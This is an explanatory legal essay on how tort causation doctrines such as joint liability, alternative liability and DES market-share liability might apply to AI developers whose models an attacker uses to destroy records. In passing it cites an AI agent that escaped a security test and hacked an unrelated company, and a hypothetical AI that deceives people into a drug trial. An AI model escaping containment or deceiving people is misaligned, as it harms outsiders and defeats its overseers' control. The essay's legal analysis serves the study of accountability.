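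Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from either of two wrongdoers liable for the same loss, but no more than the full amount in total. Suppose the attacker runs A's and B's models in parallel, both wipe the records at the same instant, and the company loses $4 million. If A and B were both careless and are jointly and severally liable, the company can collect all $4 million from A. A can then bring a contribution claim, asking a court to make B pay its fair share. If the court finds them equally at fault, B owes A $2 million. If B is bankrupt, A bears the whole loss.

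Under several liability, the company could collect only $2 million from A, and it would have to bear B's share itself if B couldn't pay. The choice between the two rules determines who bears the risk that one of the wrongdoers is insolvent or can't be found. Many American states have moved at least partly towards several liability by limiting what some defendants pay to their percentage of the fault.

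In an AI-assisted attack, the missing party will often be the attacker. In *Brown v. Wal-Mart Discount Cities* (2000), a Tennessee case in the same collection as *Anderson*, a three-year-old broke his ankle on ice and water that someone had spilled at the entrance to a shop. The jury put his damages at $2,625 and assigned 30% of the fault to Wal-Mart and 70% to the unknown person who had made the spill, so Wal-Mart would have owed $787.50. The Tennessee Supreme Court made Wal-Mart pay the full amount, because a defendant could not shift fault to someone whom the victim had no way to identify and sue. In a state without such a rule, a developer might be able to assign most of the fault to an anonymous criminal, and the victim would recover very little.

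Some courts also impose joint and several liability when each wrongdoer caused only part of the damage but nobody can separate the parts. In *Maddux v. Donaldson* (1961), the Maddux car collided with two other vehicles about 30 seconds apart. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the second driver could be liable for all of Mrs Maddux's injuries if the jury had no reasonable way to divide them between the collisions. A court might treat two developers the same way if an attacker used both their models to damage a network and investigators couldn't tell which damage each model had helped cause.

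### The attack with A's model

In the original attack, the attacker ran only A's model. That model was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to destroy the records: the attacker had access to the model, it got into the network, and nobody stopped it before it deleted the files. So pointing to B does little to help A on causation. A is like the railway whose fire arrived first. A judge could excuse A only by applying the but-for test alone.

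B's and C's models are not causes under the NESS test. Either model could complete a sufficient set only if the attacker used it, and he used neither. However careless B and C were in releasing their models, the company can't recover this loss from them unless it shows some other connection, such as an agreement among the developers to weaken their safeguards.

As with the but-for test, the company must show that its loss resulted from A's carelessness, not just from A's model. If A's fault was poor monitoring, but no reasonable system would have detected the attacker, A has a good defence that doesn't depend on B or C.

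A could argue instead that it owes little because the records would have been lost anyway. The draft that Sebok discusses warns courts against using a hypothetical event to reduce damages for an actual loss, so it gives this argument little support. Robertson cites a test that Robert Peaslee proposed in 1934, under which a competing innocent cause counts only if it had made the result certain before the defendant's act took effect. An attacker who hasn't yet opened an account with B has not made the loss certain. A's argument would be stronger if the attacker had already installed another model inside the network and set it to delete everything at midnight.

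A's position changes if B had guarded its model carefully. If B's and C's safeguards would both have stopped the attacker, he had no substitute for A's model, and it is an ordinary but-for cause. If he would have got past B's safeguards even though B had taken reasonable care, A's model still caused the loss, but A has a better argument about damages, because the company can no longer say that it would have kept its records if every developer had behaved properly, or that A deprived it of a claim against B. Even so, this alternative differs from an innocent cause such as lightning, because the attacker would have committed a deliberate wrong with either model. The company would have had a claim against him either way, although probably not one worth much.

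A lawful public source could help A more. Suppose a published manual for security staff explained every step of the intrusion, and A's model merely repeated it. A court might decide that A had not been careless, and then it would not need to consider causation. But if A's model carried out the attack itself and A had been careless in allowing this, the unread manual is only another backup, and A's model is still a cause.

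If the attacker had also used the manual to build his own program, and that program and A's model had wiped the records at the same moment, the case would closely resemble *Anderson*. A Minnesota court that followed *Anderson* would hold A liable for the full loss. A Wisconsin court would have to decide whether its exception for natural fires also covers a blameless author whose work a criminal misused, and the 2022 draft does not resolve that question.

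## Tort law when the supplier cannot be identified

When the attacker ran one of three open-weight models and nobody can tell which, the company will have trouble proving causation. Only one of the models contributed to the damage, unlike in the case of the merging fires, but a claimant must ordinarily prove that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If there is a one-in-three chance that each developer supplied the model, the company recovers nothing from any of them, even if all three were careless.

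### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail shooting with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Summers had walked uphill, in full view of the other two, when a quail flew up between them. Both men fired toward him from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The trial judge found both men careless but did not determine whose gun had caused the eye injury, which accounted for most of the damages.

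Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Summers v. Tice*, Carter (1948) upheld the judgment against both hunters. If Summers had to prove which of them hit him, each could avoid liability by blaming the other. Carter therefore reversed the burden of proof, so that each hunter had to show that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and Carter left them to divide the damages between themselves. Other courts had reached the same result by treating people who hunt together as acting in concert. Carter thought this stretched the idea of concerted action too far. He reasoned instead that it would be unfair to leave an innocent person without a remedy because two people had wronged him and he could not prove which one had caused the injury.

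The rule, known as alternative liability, is now widely accepted for cases like this one, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of possible culprits rises. Each of two hunters is as likely as not to have fired the pellet, but if there were a hundred, any of them could have to pay for the whole injury despite a 99% chance of not having caused it.

### The DES cases

That difficulty became pressing in the 1970s because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Nobody had patented it, and hundreds of companies made it to essentially the same formula. In 1971, after researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, American regulators stopped its use in pregnancy. The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then, pharmacies had destroyed their records and few mothers could remember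 what the pills looked like. Even a prescription for a particular brand proved little, because pharmacists generally dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

Judith Sindell, who had had a malignant tumour removed, sued eleven companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Mosk (1980) explained why the rule about the hunters from *Summers* would not help her as it stood. Everyone who could have fired the pellet in *Summers* was in court, but about 200 companies had made DES and only five were still involved in Sindell's appeal. Quite possibly none of those five had made the pills her mother took. Mosk also rejected the claim that the companies had acted in concert. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but this did not amount to a common plan to leave the drug untested.

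The court instead adopted market-share liability, which applies when several companies make an interchangeable product and the claimant cannot identify which of them made the one that caused the harm. A law student, Naomi Sheiner, had proposed a version of it two years earlier. The claimant must sue companies that together had a "substantial share" of the market. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its sales unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

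The California court never set a minimum percentage for a substantial share of the market, but in a 1985 opinion by Mosk it held that 10% of national sales was not enough. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), also by Mosk, the court settled that liability is several, meaning that each company is liable only for its own market share. A claimant who sues companies with 70% of the market therefore recovers 70% of her loss and bears the rest herself.

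### One thousand victims

Suppose three companies make an identical drug. Alder sells 50% of the pills, Birch 30% and Cedar 20%. The drug injures 1,000 people, each of whom loses $100,000, and none can identify which company made the pills they took. Under the ordinary rule they recover nothing, because no company is more likely than not to have caused any particular injury.

Under market-share liability, each victim collects $50,000 from Alder, $30,000 from Birch and $20,000 from Cedar. Over all the cases, Alder pays $50 million. Since the pills are equally dangerous, about 500 of the victims took Alder's, and their losses also come to about $50 million. The true number might differ from 500 by chance, but usually by no more than about 30. With only ten victims, Alder's pills could easily have injured three or seven of them instead of five, so Alder's payments would match the losses it caused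 much less closely.

The payments are wrong in every individual case. If the victim took Cedar's pills, Cedar pays only $20,000 of the $100,000 loss it alone caused, and the other two together pay $80,000 for harm they did not cause. The errors cancel out only across many cases, and only if courts treat those cases alike.

They also don't cancel out if some victims can identify the maker. Suppose Alder stamped its name on some of its pills, and 200 of its victims can prove they took them. Those victims sue Alder in the ordinary way and collect $20 million. Only 300 of the remaining 800 victims, or 37.5%, took Alder's pills. If the court still charges Alder 50% of their losses, it pays another $40 million, or $60 million in total. To avoid overcharging Alder, the court would have to base its share on the injuries that nobody can trace.

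### New York's version

Letting companies prove their innocence causes a different distortion. Suppose all of Cedar's pills were blue, and 400 of the victims are sure they took white ones. In California, Cedar owes those 400 nothing and pays 20% of the other victims' losses, or $12 million, although its pills caused losses of about $20 million. The 400 recover only 80% of what they lost.

New York's highest court rejected this defence in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). A company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share even to a woman who could not have taken its pills. The court considered it a windfall for a company to avoid liability because its pills happened to be easy to recognise. Under this rule Cedar pays 20% of all the losses, or $20 million. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019), a survey of the doctrine, describes New York's changes to market-share liability as the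 greatest that any state made.

The New York court also used each company's share of the national market, so judges did not have to reconstruct decades-old sales in one town or pharmacy. As a result, a company that had never sold a pill in New York could have to pay New Yorkers. This would be fair overall if every state applied the same rule, because New York's suppliers would also pay victims elsewhere, but few states applied it. Each company was liable only for its own share (several liability), so a victim still lost the share of any company that had gone out of business.

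### Why the backup supplier was no defence

The DES cases are also relevant to the no-difference argument. If one company had never made DES, the pharmacist would usually have dispensed a rival's identical pills, and the daughter would have been injured anyway. So for most victims, no single company's decision to make the drug was a but-for cause of the injury. Under *Sindell*, a company can avoid liability by proving that it did not supply the pills, but not by proving that a rival would have supplied them instead.

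As with two carelessly started fires, the fair comparison is with a world in which *nobody* had done wrong. In that world, Mindy Hymowitz, who had a hysterectomy at 24, would have been unharmed. Interchangeability therefore works against the companies. It makes each company's argument that it made no difference more plausible, but it also makes sales a fair measure of how much harm the company's pills caused.

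### What makes products interchangeable

Courts usually limit market-share liability to "fungible" products, but they have used the word in several senses. Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), argues that what matters is whether each unit carries the same risk. Similar appearance or purpose may make products harder to trace, but it doesn't make sales a good measure of the harm each company caused. DES pills came in various colours and shapes, some with lettering, but sales still worked as a measure because a given dose was equally dangerous whoever made it.

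Whether products pose the same risk depends on the unit used to compare them. A federal court in New York allowed market-share claims over a petrol additive that made up between 2% and 15% of each gallon, because the additive was equally harmful wherever it appeared. Another court refused such claims over benzene, which made up between zero and 5% of the products at issue. Both courts could have compared the products by the amount of the harmful ingredient they contained.

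Courts have disagreed about lead paint claims. In *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a girl who had lived from 1972 to 1978 in an apartment with two layers of lead paint. Her expert thought the first layer was applied between 1933 and 1939 and the second between 1955 and 1969. Companies' market shares changed over those years, and the court found the periods too long to give a reliable estimate of who had supplied the paint. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a similar claim in 1997, partly because paints contained different amounts of lead, in forms that the body absorbs to different degrees. It can also be hard to prove that lead caused a child's difficulties, whereas the cancer in the DES cases pointed strongly to the drug.

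Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). It allowed a boy to sue the makers of white lead pigment even though they had used different chemical processes, and it required each maker to prove that it had not sold pigment at the relevant time or place. The court built on its 1984 DES decision, which had treated market share as one of several factors in dividing responsibility. The state legislature sharply restricted such claims in 2011.

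### Handguns in New York

A gun case raised the further question of how to treat companies whose conduct differs. In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, shooting victims and their families claimed that gun makers had carelessly allowed handguns to reach criminals. One victim, Stephen Fox, was left with a bullet permanently in his brain, and the police never found the gun. In 1999 a federal jury awarded Fox and his mother $4 million in damages. Three makers were to pay according to their shares of the market for handguns of the calibre used to shoot him (6.8%, 6.03% and 0.23%), about $520,000 in total.

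The judge, Jack Weinstein, had also suggested a more ambitious theory, that the illegal gun market was the real cause of the shootings and that every maker who carelessly supplied it had helped to sustain it. Under this theory, a victim could sue the whole industry even if the police had recovered the gun and knew who made it. The theory turns a case with an unidentified source into one in which many contributions add up to the harm.

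In the 2001 appeal, *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court unanimously refused to apply market-share liability. It said that guns are not identical and that victims can often identify the maker. It also said that the companies had marketed their guns differently and so contributed to the illegal market in different ways and to different extents. A company's sales therefore didn't measure how much risk its carelessness had created. The court had already rejected the negligence claims on another ground, so its reasoning about market-share liability was not essential to the result.

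Rostron, who used to work for a gun-control organisation and represented parties in some of these cases, thinks the court was wrong about identification. Criminals usually take their guns with them, and evidence in a similar case suggested that Boston's police could identify the maker in fewer than 5% of gun incidents. He agrees with the court about risk, because a company that sells mainly hunting rifles may supply few criminals, however large its sales.

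Some commentators also argued that the victims' evidence showed at most that careless distribution had made criminals more likely to get guns, and could not show that any particular shooting would not have happened without it. Market-share liability doesn't solve that problem, because it helps victims who know that a wrongful product caused their injury but not who made it.

### Weighting shares by danger

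Rostron proposes that courts keep dividing liability but stop relying only on sales. If Cedar's pills were three times as dangerous as the others, courts would count each of Cedar's pills three times. The weights would then be 50 for Alder, 30 for Birch and 60 for Cedar, so Alder would pay about 36% of each loss, Birch 21% and Cedar 43%. Without the weighting, Cedar would pay 20%.

A New Jersey judge, William Dreier, attempted something similar in 1987. The parents of a girl with brain damage blamed a vaccine but could not say who had made it, and one company claimed that its version was markedly safer. Dreier would have divided liability by market share, then used the companies' records of harmful reactions to reduce the share of any company that proved its vaccine safer. The state's Supreme Court reversed his decision in 1989 because it was concerned that such liability would discourage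 vaccine production. It also noted that a federal scheme already compensated victims.

Without test results, experts could estimate how dangerous each product is. Courts could also base shares on the injuries that investigators can trace, instead of on sales. American authorities traced more than 240,000 guns in 2002. Rifles and shotguns made up over half of the guns sold each year but less than a quarter of those traced, so shares based on the traces would differ greatly from market shares. The traced guns may not be typical of all guns that criminals use, but Rostron replies that many cities ask for a trace of every crime gun their police recover, and that tort law requires only a reasonable estimate. A Massachusetts court rejected the method in 2002, partly because no earlier case had defined market share as anything other than a company's actual share of the market.

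The proposal can't help if the claimant doesn't know roughly when the product was made, if the defect affected only one maker's product, or if something else may have caused the injury. Lawyers drafting the Third Restatement thought that even ordinary market-share cases were expensive to run and that adjusting for danger would make them more expensive. Rostron would have courts weigh the victims' need for a remedy against how closely the payments could match the risks. This test is sensible but leaves a great deal to the individual judge.

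Page wants legislatures to settle the rules. According to a draft of the Restatement, no more than twenty American jurisdictions had decided by 2005 whether to accept market-share liability, and nine had rejected it. State courts often said that such a change was for the legislature, and federal courts applying state law were unwilling to assume that a state would accept it. Page therefore drafted a model statute that brings the case law together and gives victims of generic products a right to sue when they can't identify the maker. He expects few people to need it, but gives the example of objects that several companies produce on 3D printers from the same blueprint. Passing a statute in advance would warn companies that they could be liable even for untraceable products, but legislators would have to choose between the California and New York rules before knowing what the next case would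 look like.

### The English asbestos cases

English courts faced a similar problem in cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and medical experts could not determine whose fibres had started the disease. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a victim needed to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

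*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the victim had breathed in asbestos while working for two companies, one of them now insolvent, and while self-employed. The House of Lords held each employer liable only in proportion to the risk it had created. This closely resembles several liability in the DES cases, except that the court measured exposure instead of sales. Within three months Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes the responsible employers jointly and severally liable, so solvent employers and their insurers, not victims, bear the share of an employer that cannot pay.

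In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), Enid Costello had worked in the office of a factory where her employer's asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere. The chance that the factory's asbestos had caused her illness was therefore only about 15% (18 out of 118). The Supreme Court held that the claim could succeed without proof that her employer had doubled the risk, and the Act made the employer liable for the full loss. In a market-share case, a company with a 15% chance of being the source would have paid 15% of the loss.

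The Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer, but each employer paid only in proportion to the exposure it had caused, as in *Barker*. The courts have also limited the exception to cases where the possible causes work in much the same way. They had earlier refused to relax the usual rules of causation for a premature baby whose blindness might have come from too much oxygen or from one of several unrelated conditions. The American requirement that products be interchangeable serves a similar purpose.

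| Rule | What each defendant owes | Can it escape by proving it was not the source? | Who bears the share of a defendant that can't pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | The whole loss | Yes | The other defendants |
| *Sindell*, after 1988 | Its share of the market | Yes | The victim |
| *Hymowitz* | Its share of the national market | No, if it sold the drug for use in pregnancy | The victim |
| *Barker* | Its share of the risk | Yes, but the science rarely permits such proof | The victim |
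| Compensation Act 2006 | The whole loss | Yes, but the science rarely permits such proof | The other defendants |

### Paying for harm someone else caused

The main objection to all these rules is that a defendant may pay for an injury it had nothing to do with. Justice Richardson raised this objection in his dissent in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, complaining that claimants could win substantial damages without proof that any defendant had even probably caused their injuries. In his view, reversing the burden of proof did not make the search for truth fairer, because the companies were as unable to disprove causation as the victims were to prove it, so the reversal simply ensured that the victims would win.

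Rostron replies that refusing a remedy also produces errors, and that all of them favour the wrongdoers. In the example of the 1,000 victims, without a remedy, no company pays for any injury it caused. Under market-share liability, no company pays much more in total than it would have paid if the evidence had survived. This reply is strong when a company faces many claims. It is weaker when there is only one victim, because if a company pays for harm someone else caused, there are no later cases that might correct the error.

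Other scholars answer that the company is paying for the risk, which it certainly imposed. Wright, who developed the NESS test, read *Sindell* this way in 1985. Geistfeld, in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006), explains why such a rule might still make victims wait until they are injured. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, allowing everyone who took it to sue for the risk could produce 10,000 small claims. Requiring them to wait would leave one claim and give the money to the person who needs it. But Geistfeld doubts that judges understand the law this way. If the injury were the risk itself, market-share liability would be uncontroversial, but many courts have rejected it as a radical departure from the rules of causation.

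Geistfeld argues that the claimant proves causation against the defendants as a group. Summers could show that the two hunters as a group had caused his injury, but could not show that either man had. In the DES cases, the same reasoning applies to the group of manufacturers, and each company's market share limits what it owes. Geistfeld finds similar grouping in other areas, including asbestos cases, so he sees market-share liability as an extension of accepted law. The argument fits *Sindell* better than *Hymowitz*, which holds a company liable even if it proves it did not make the pills. Such a company no longer belongs to the group that might have injured this victim, so we have to justify its liability by the risk it created or by the total it should pay over many cases.

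Each of these replies depends on the defendants being at fault. According to Rostron, American courts generally refuse to apply these rules unless the claimant proves wrongdoing by *every* member of the group that might have caused the injury. If Birch had tested its drug properly and reasonably thought it safe, a victim who could not rule out Birch's pills might lose her claim against Alder and Cedar too. English law is more generous to claimants in mesothelioma cases. The careless employers had to pay even though Barker had caused some of his own exposure and nobody was at fault for the background asbestos that Costello breathed.

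## Applying these liability rules to AI developers

A company suing over an attack must show that the attacker used an AI model before it can argue about whose model it was. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if she does, what she can prove depends largely on how the developer released its model.

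### Logs and open weights

When A runs its model on its own computers, every request passes through A's systems, and A can record the account, the time and the conversation. Those records could show that A's model issued the commands that deleted the company's files. They could also clear A, for example if nobody was using the suspected account that night. With good records, investigators can reconstruct events in detail. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI agent that escaped from a security test and broke into an unrelated company over four and a half days. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 of its actions.

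If the attacker instead downloads C's open-weight model and runs it on his own machine, C has nothing to record. The police might find a copy of the model when they seize the machine. If he has wiped the machine, the victim company is in much the same position as the daughters in the DES cases. Records from hosted models can also have gaps. An attacker may use a stolen account, and a developer that deletes conversations after a month will have no record of the attack if the victim discovers the intrusion after three months.

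The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the causation requirement gives a developer a reason to choose the riskier way of releasing a model, because victims find it harder to prove that an attacker used a particular open-weight model. Suppose that if developer A hosts its model, ten attackers will each use it to do $4 million of damage, and nine in ten victims will be able to prove the source. If A is liable whenever a victim can prove the source, it should expect to pay $36 million. If A instead publishes the weights, thirty attackers will each do the same damage, tripling the total, but only one in twenty victims will be able to prove the source, so A should expect to pay $6 million.

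Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose if a victim sues. But a jury will consider A's carelessness only if a victim can connect A's model to an attack, which 19 in 20 victims in the example cannot do.

### Connecting the carelessness to the loss

A victim who can identify the model must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. If developer A tested its model too little, the victim has to show that better testing would have prevented the attack, perhaps because A would have cancelled the release or added a safeguard. This may be hard to prove because nobody can trace exactly why a model produced a given answer.

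Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the burden of proof when it would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, for example, the victim can rarely prove that she would have obeyed a warning, so many courts presume that she would have. Judge Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), writing that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crew member fell overboard. His shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him, and the captain decided not to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages.

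Jurors also tend to decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. If A had ignored repeated warnings about intrusions, the company's case might reach a jury even if the company could not prove exactly when proper monitoring would have caught the attacker.

This leniency helps when evidence is missing, but the no-difference argument doesn't depend on missing evidence. Nobody knew whether the sailor in *Gardner* could have survived, whereas a court considering the attack on the company might know that the attacker had a second account with B and would have used it. If so, presuming that A's carelessness made the difference would contradict the evidence. The court would need a rule for causes that were each enough to produce the harm on their own, such as section 27 of the Third Restatement or the NESS test.

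Legal writing on AI has tended to omit this problem. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give the example of a criminal who uses a poorly guarded AI system to build a computer worm, and they stipulate that he could not have built it without that system. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that may have enabled an attack the criminal would not otherwise have carried out. In both examples the model is, or may be, a but-for cause, but it is much less likely to be one when several developers supply the same capability.

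### What developers have argued in court

The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots' alleged harm to their own users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought after the suicide of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida held at an early stage that the chatbot was a product for product liability purposes. Google remained a defendant even though it had not deployed the chatbot. According to Hilbert, this was because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

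OpenAI filed its answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case about another teenager's suicide, in November 2025. It said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that the teenager had a mental illness before he used the chatbot. Ramakrishnan found no case about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour in which the developer pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions.

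OpenAI's point about illness could support a claim that the death would have happened anyway, but illness is an innocent cause, not a competing supplier. If a court found that the illness would have caused the death by itself, it would face the dispute over innocent causes that has divided American lawyers since *Anderson*. The conversations in such cases show which chatbot was involved, so the victim's family does not have to choose between suspects. A teenager who confides in one chatbot is also not searching for a willing supplier, as the attacker was. These lawsuits are therefore at best an indirect guide to how a court would treat a developer that pointed to a rival's model.

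### The case for strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would hold developers strictly liable. They would pay for the harm their models cause however careful they were, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) starts by observing that developers impose risks on outsiders without bearing the cost. If they had to pay for the resulting harm, they would adopt any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including precautions that no court or regulator had thought of.

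Weil doubts that negligence law can achieve this. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he compares a developer to the driver of a large SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have sufficed. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees and argues that a court could find the release of a dangerous model negligent in itself. He cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 House of Lords case, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

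They also disagree about disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release because a jury might clear it for taking more care.

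Weil would address the same problem with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million to each victim's award, so that the developer pays for the whole risk while it can still afford to. He acknowledges that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss. He would also have legislatures require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

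Strict liability would remove the dispute over whether better monitoring would have stopped the attacker. But the company would still not know which open-weight model he ran, and A could still argue that B would have served him. A narrower strict liability rule might not apply to the attack. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would hold a developer liable for an AI system's wrongful conduct only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it, and the attacker intended to wipe the records.

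Replaceability also complicates the economic argument. If A and B would each serve every attacker the other refused, neither release adds risk, yet each developer would have to pay for all the damage its own model does. Charging each developer only for the risk it added would avoid this apparent overcharge, but then neither would pay anything or have a financial reason to improve its safeguards. Making both pay in full for attacks with their own models gives them that reason and leaves attackers with fewer models to use.

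### Shares for models that differ

When nobody can identify which model was used, a court could consider market-share liability, the rule from *Sindell*. But AI models, unlike DES pills, are not equally dangerous. They differ in how often their safeguards fail, what they can do and how much they cost. A careful developer would surely cite these differences against applying the rule, as New York's highest court did in the handgun case.

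Differences in price are enough to make revenue a poor basis for dividing liability. A company that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from the copy that wiped the records, and a cheap hosted model may answer far more requests per dollar than an expensive one. Usage is a better starting point, but courts would have to adjust it for how dangerous each model is, as Rostron proposed for other products.

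Suppose A has 60% of all usage, B has 30% and C has 10%. Dangerous requests make up the same fraction of each developer's traffic, and the three models receive 100,000 of them in total. A's safeguards fail on 1% of the dangerous requests it receives, B's on 2% and C's on 20%.

| Developer | Dangerous requests received | Safeguards fail on | Dangerous requests answered | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
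| A | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 19% |
| B | 30,000 | 2% | 600 | 19% |
| C | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 62% |

If the company lost $4 million and liability were divided by usage alone, A would pay $2.4 million, B $1.2 million and C $400,000. With the risk weighting, A and B would each pay $750,000 and C would pay $2.5 million. C has a sixth of A's usage but answers more than three times as many dangerous requests.

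The shares depend on which models attackers use and how capable those models are. If attackers send equal numbers of dangerous requests to all three models, perhaps because A's refusals have driven many of them away, the shares become about 4% for A, 9% for B and 87% for C. If attackers are instead distributed as in the table, but C's answers lead to a successful intrusion only half as often as A's or B's, C's share falls from 62% to 45%, and A and B owe about 27% each.

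Logs also change the shares, which should cover only untraced attacks, as with Alder's stamped pills. Suppose investigators can use A's and B's logs to trace 90% of the dangerous answers those two models gave, while C's model is open-weight and leaves no trace. The untraced answers then number 60 for A, 60 for B and 2,000 for C. C should therefore pay about 94% of the losses from attacks where the model can't be identified, and A and B should pay directly for the attacks traced to them.

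A rule like the one in *Sindell* would also give A a reason to keep complete logs, because A could avoid paying by proving that its model was not involved. Under the ordinary rule, A has little need for such records, because the victim has to prove that A is responsible. C would lose much of the advantage that Ramakrishnan describes, because untraceable attacks would cost it money too.

### Missing data and missing suppliers

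No single party has all the figures in the table. A and B know how many requests they serve, but may treat the numbers as trade secrets until a court orders disclosure. Nobody knows how much people use C's model. Websites can count downloads, but a downloaded copy may never be run, or may serve thousands of customers.

Failure rates would have to come from tests that put the same dangerous requests to every model, with each model in the form attackers could use. A government tester such as AISI could run them. The tests would also have to be run around the time of the attack, because A may strengthen its safeguards from one week to the next. For C, the relevant failure rate may be that of a copy whose safeguards someone has removed, which could be close to 100%. The number of dangerous requests is the hardest figure to obtain, because a developer can count only the requests it detects, and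 the ones it misses matter most.

Some suppliers would not pay even if the shares were perfect. Suppose C is bankrupt, or based in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. If each developer owes only its own share, the company recovers $1.5 million of its $4 million from A and B. If liability is joint and several, it can collect the full amount from A, although A's share of the risk was only 19%. A court could also divide C's share between A and B, so that each pays $2 million. In each case, someone other than C pays for C's weak safeguards. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he doubts it is feasible.

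Leaving out anonymous suppliers inflates the shares of the known developers. Suppose someone using a pseudonym uploaded a fourth model with no safeguards, and it answered another 800 dangerous requests. The true shares would be 15% each for A and B, 50% for C and 20% for the unknown uploader. A court that left out the fourth model would hold A liable for 19%. If the uploader's model was a modified copy of C's, the court could attribute those 800 answers to C, reasoning that C should have expected people to remove its safeguards.

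### A bill for the supply chain of one model

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* takes that approach to modified copies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published this model bill in July 2026 for American states to adopt. It would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer would not count as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. But a change would not count as a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable it. If C published its weights knowing that users could strip out the safeguards, C would remain the manufacturer of the stripped copy.

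When a defective model causes harm, its developer, its distributors and the businesses that deploy it would be jointly and severally liable if each one's conduct was a proximate cause. A victim could therefore collect the full damages from the developer, which could then claim contributions from the others. Courts would consider how much each business contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm when dividing the loss. Contracts that made smaller businesses cover the developer's liability would be void.

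These provisions all apply within the supply chain of a single model. They would help a company that had identified A's model but wasn't sure whether to blame A or a firm that had built a service on the model. They would not make B or C liable for an attack with A's model, or let a victim sue all three when nobody knows which model the attacker used. If the attacker used A's model to get in and B's to destroy the records, the bill doesn't specify how to divide the loss between the two supply chains.

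Developers would have to keep safety records, including logs of their models' behaviour, for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference about the factors that determine whether the model was defective, such as its monitoring and testing. This inference would not establish that the attacker had used the model. The records could still help victims identify hosted models, but developers cannot log the behaviour of models that other people run on their own computers.

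### Sharing losses across the industry

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that leading AI developers share liability for catastrophes. The developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, the other leading developers would cover the rest in proportion to how risky they were. Friedman models this on American state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails. If one developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $40 billion, the others would together owe the remaining $60 billion.

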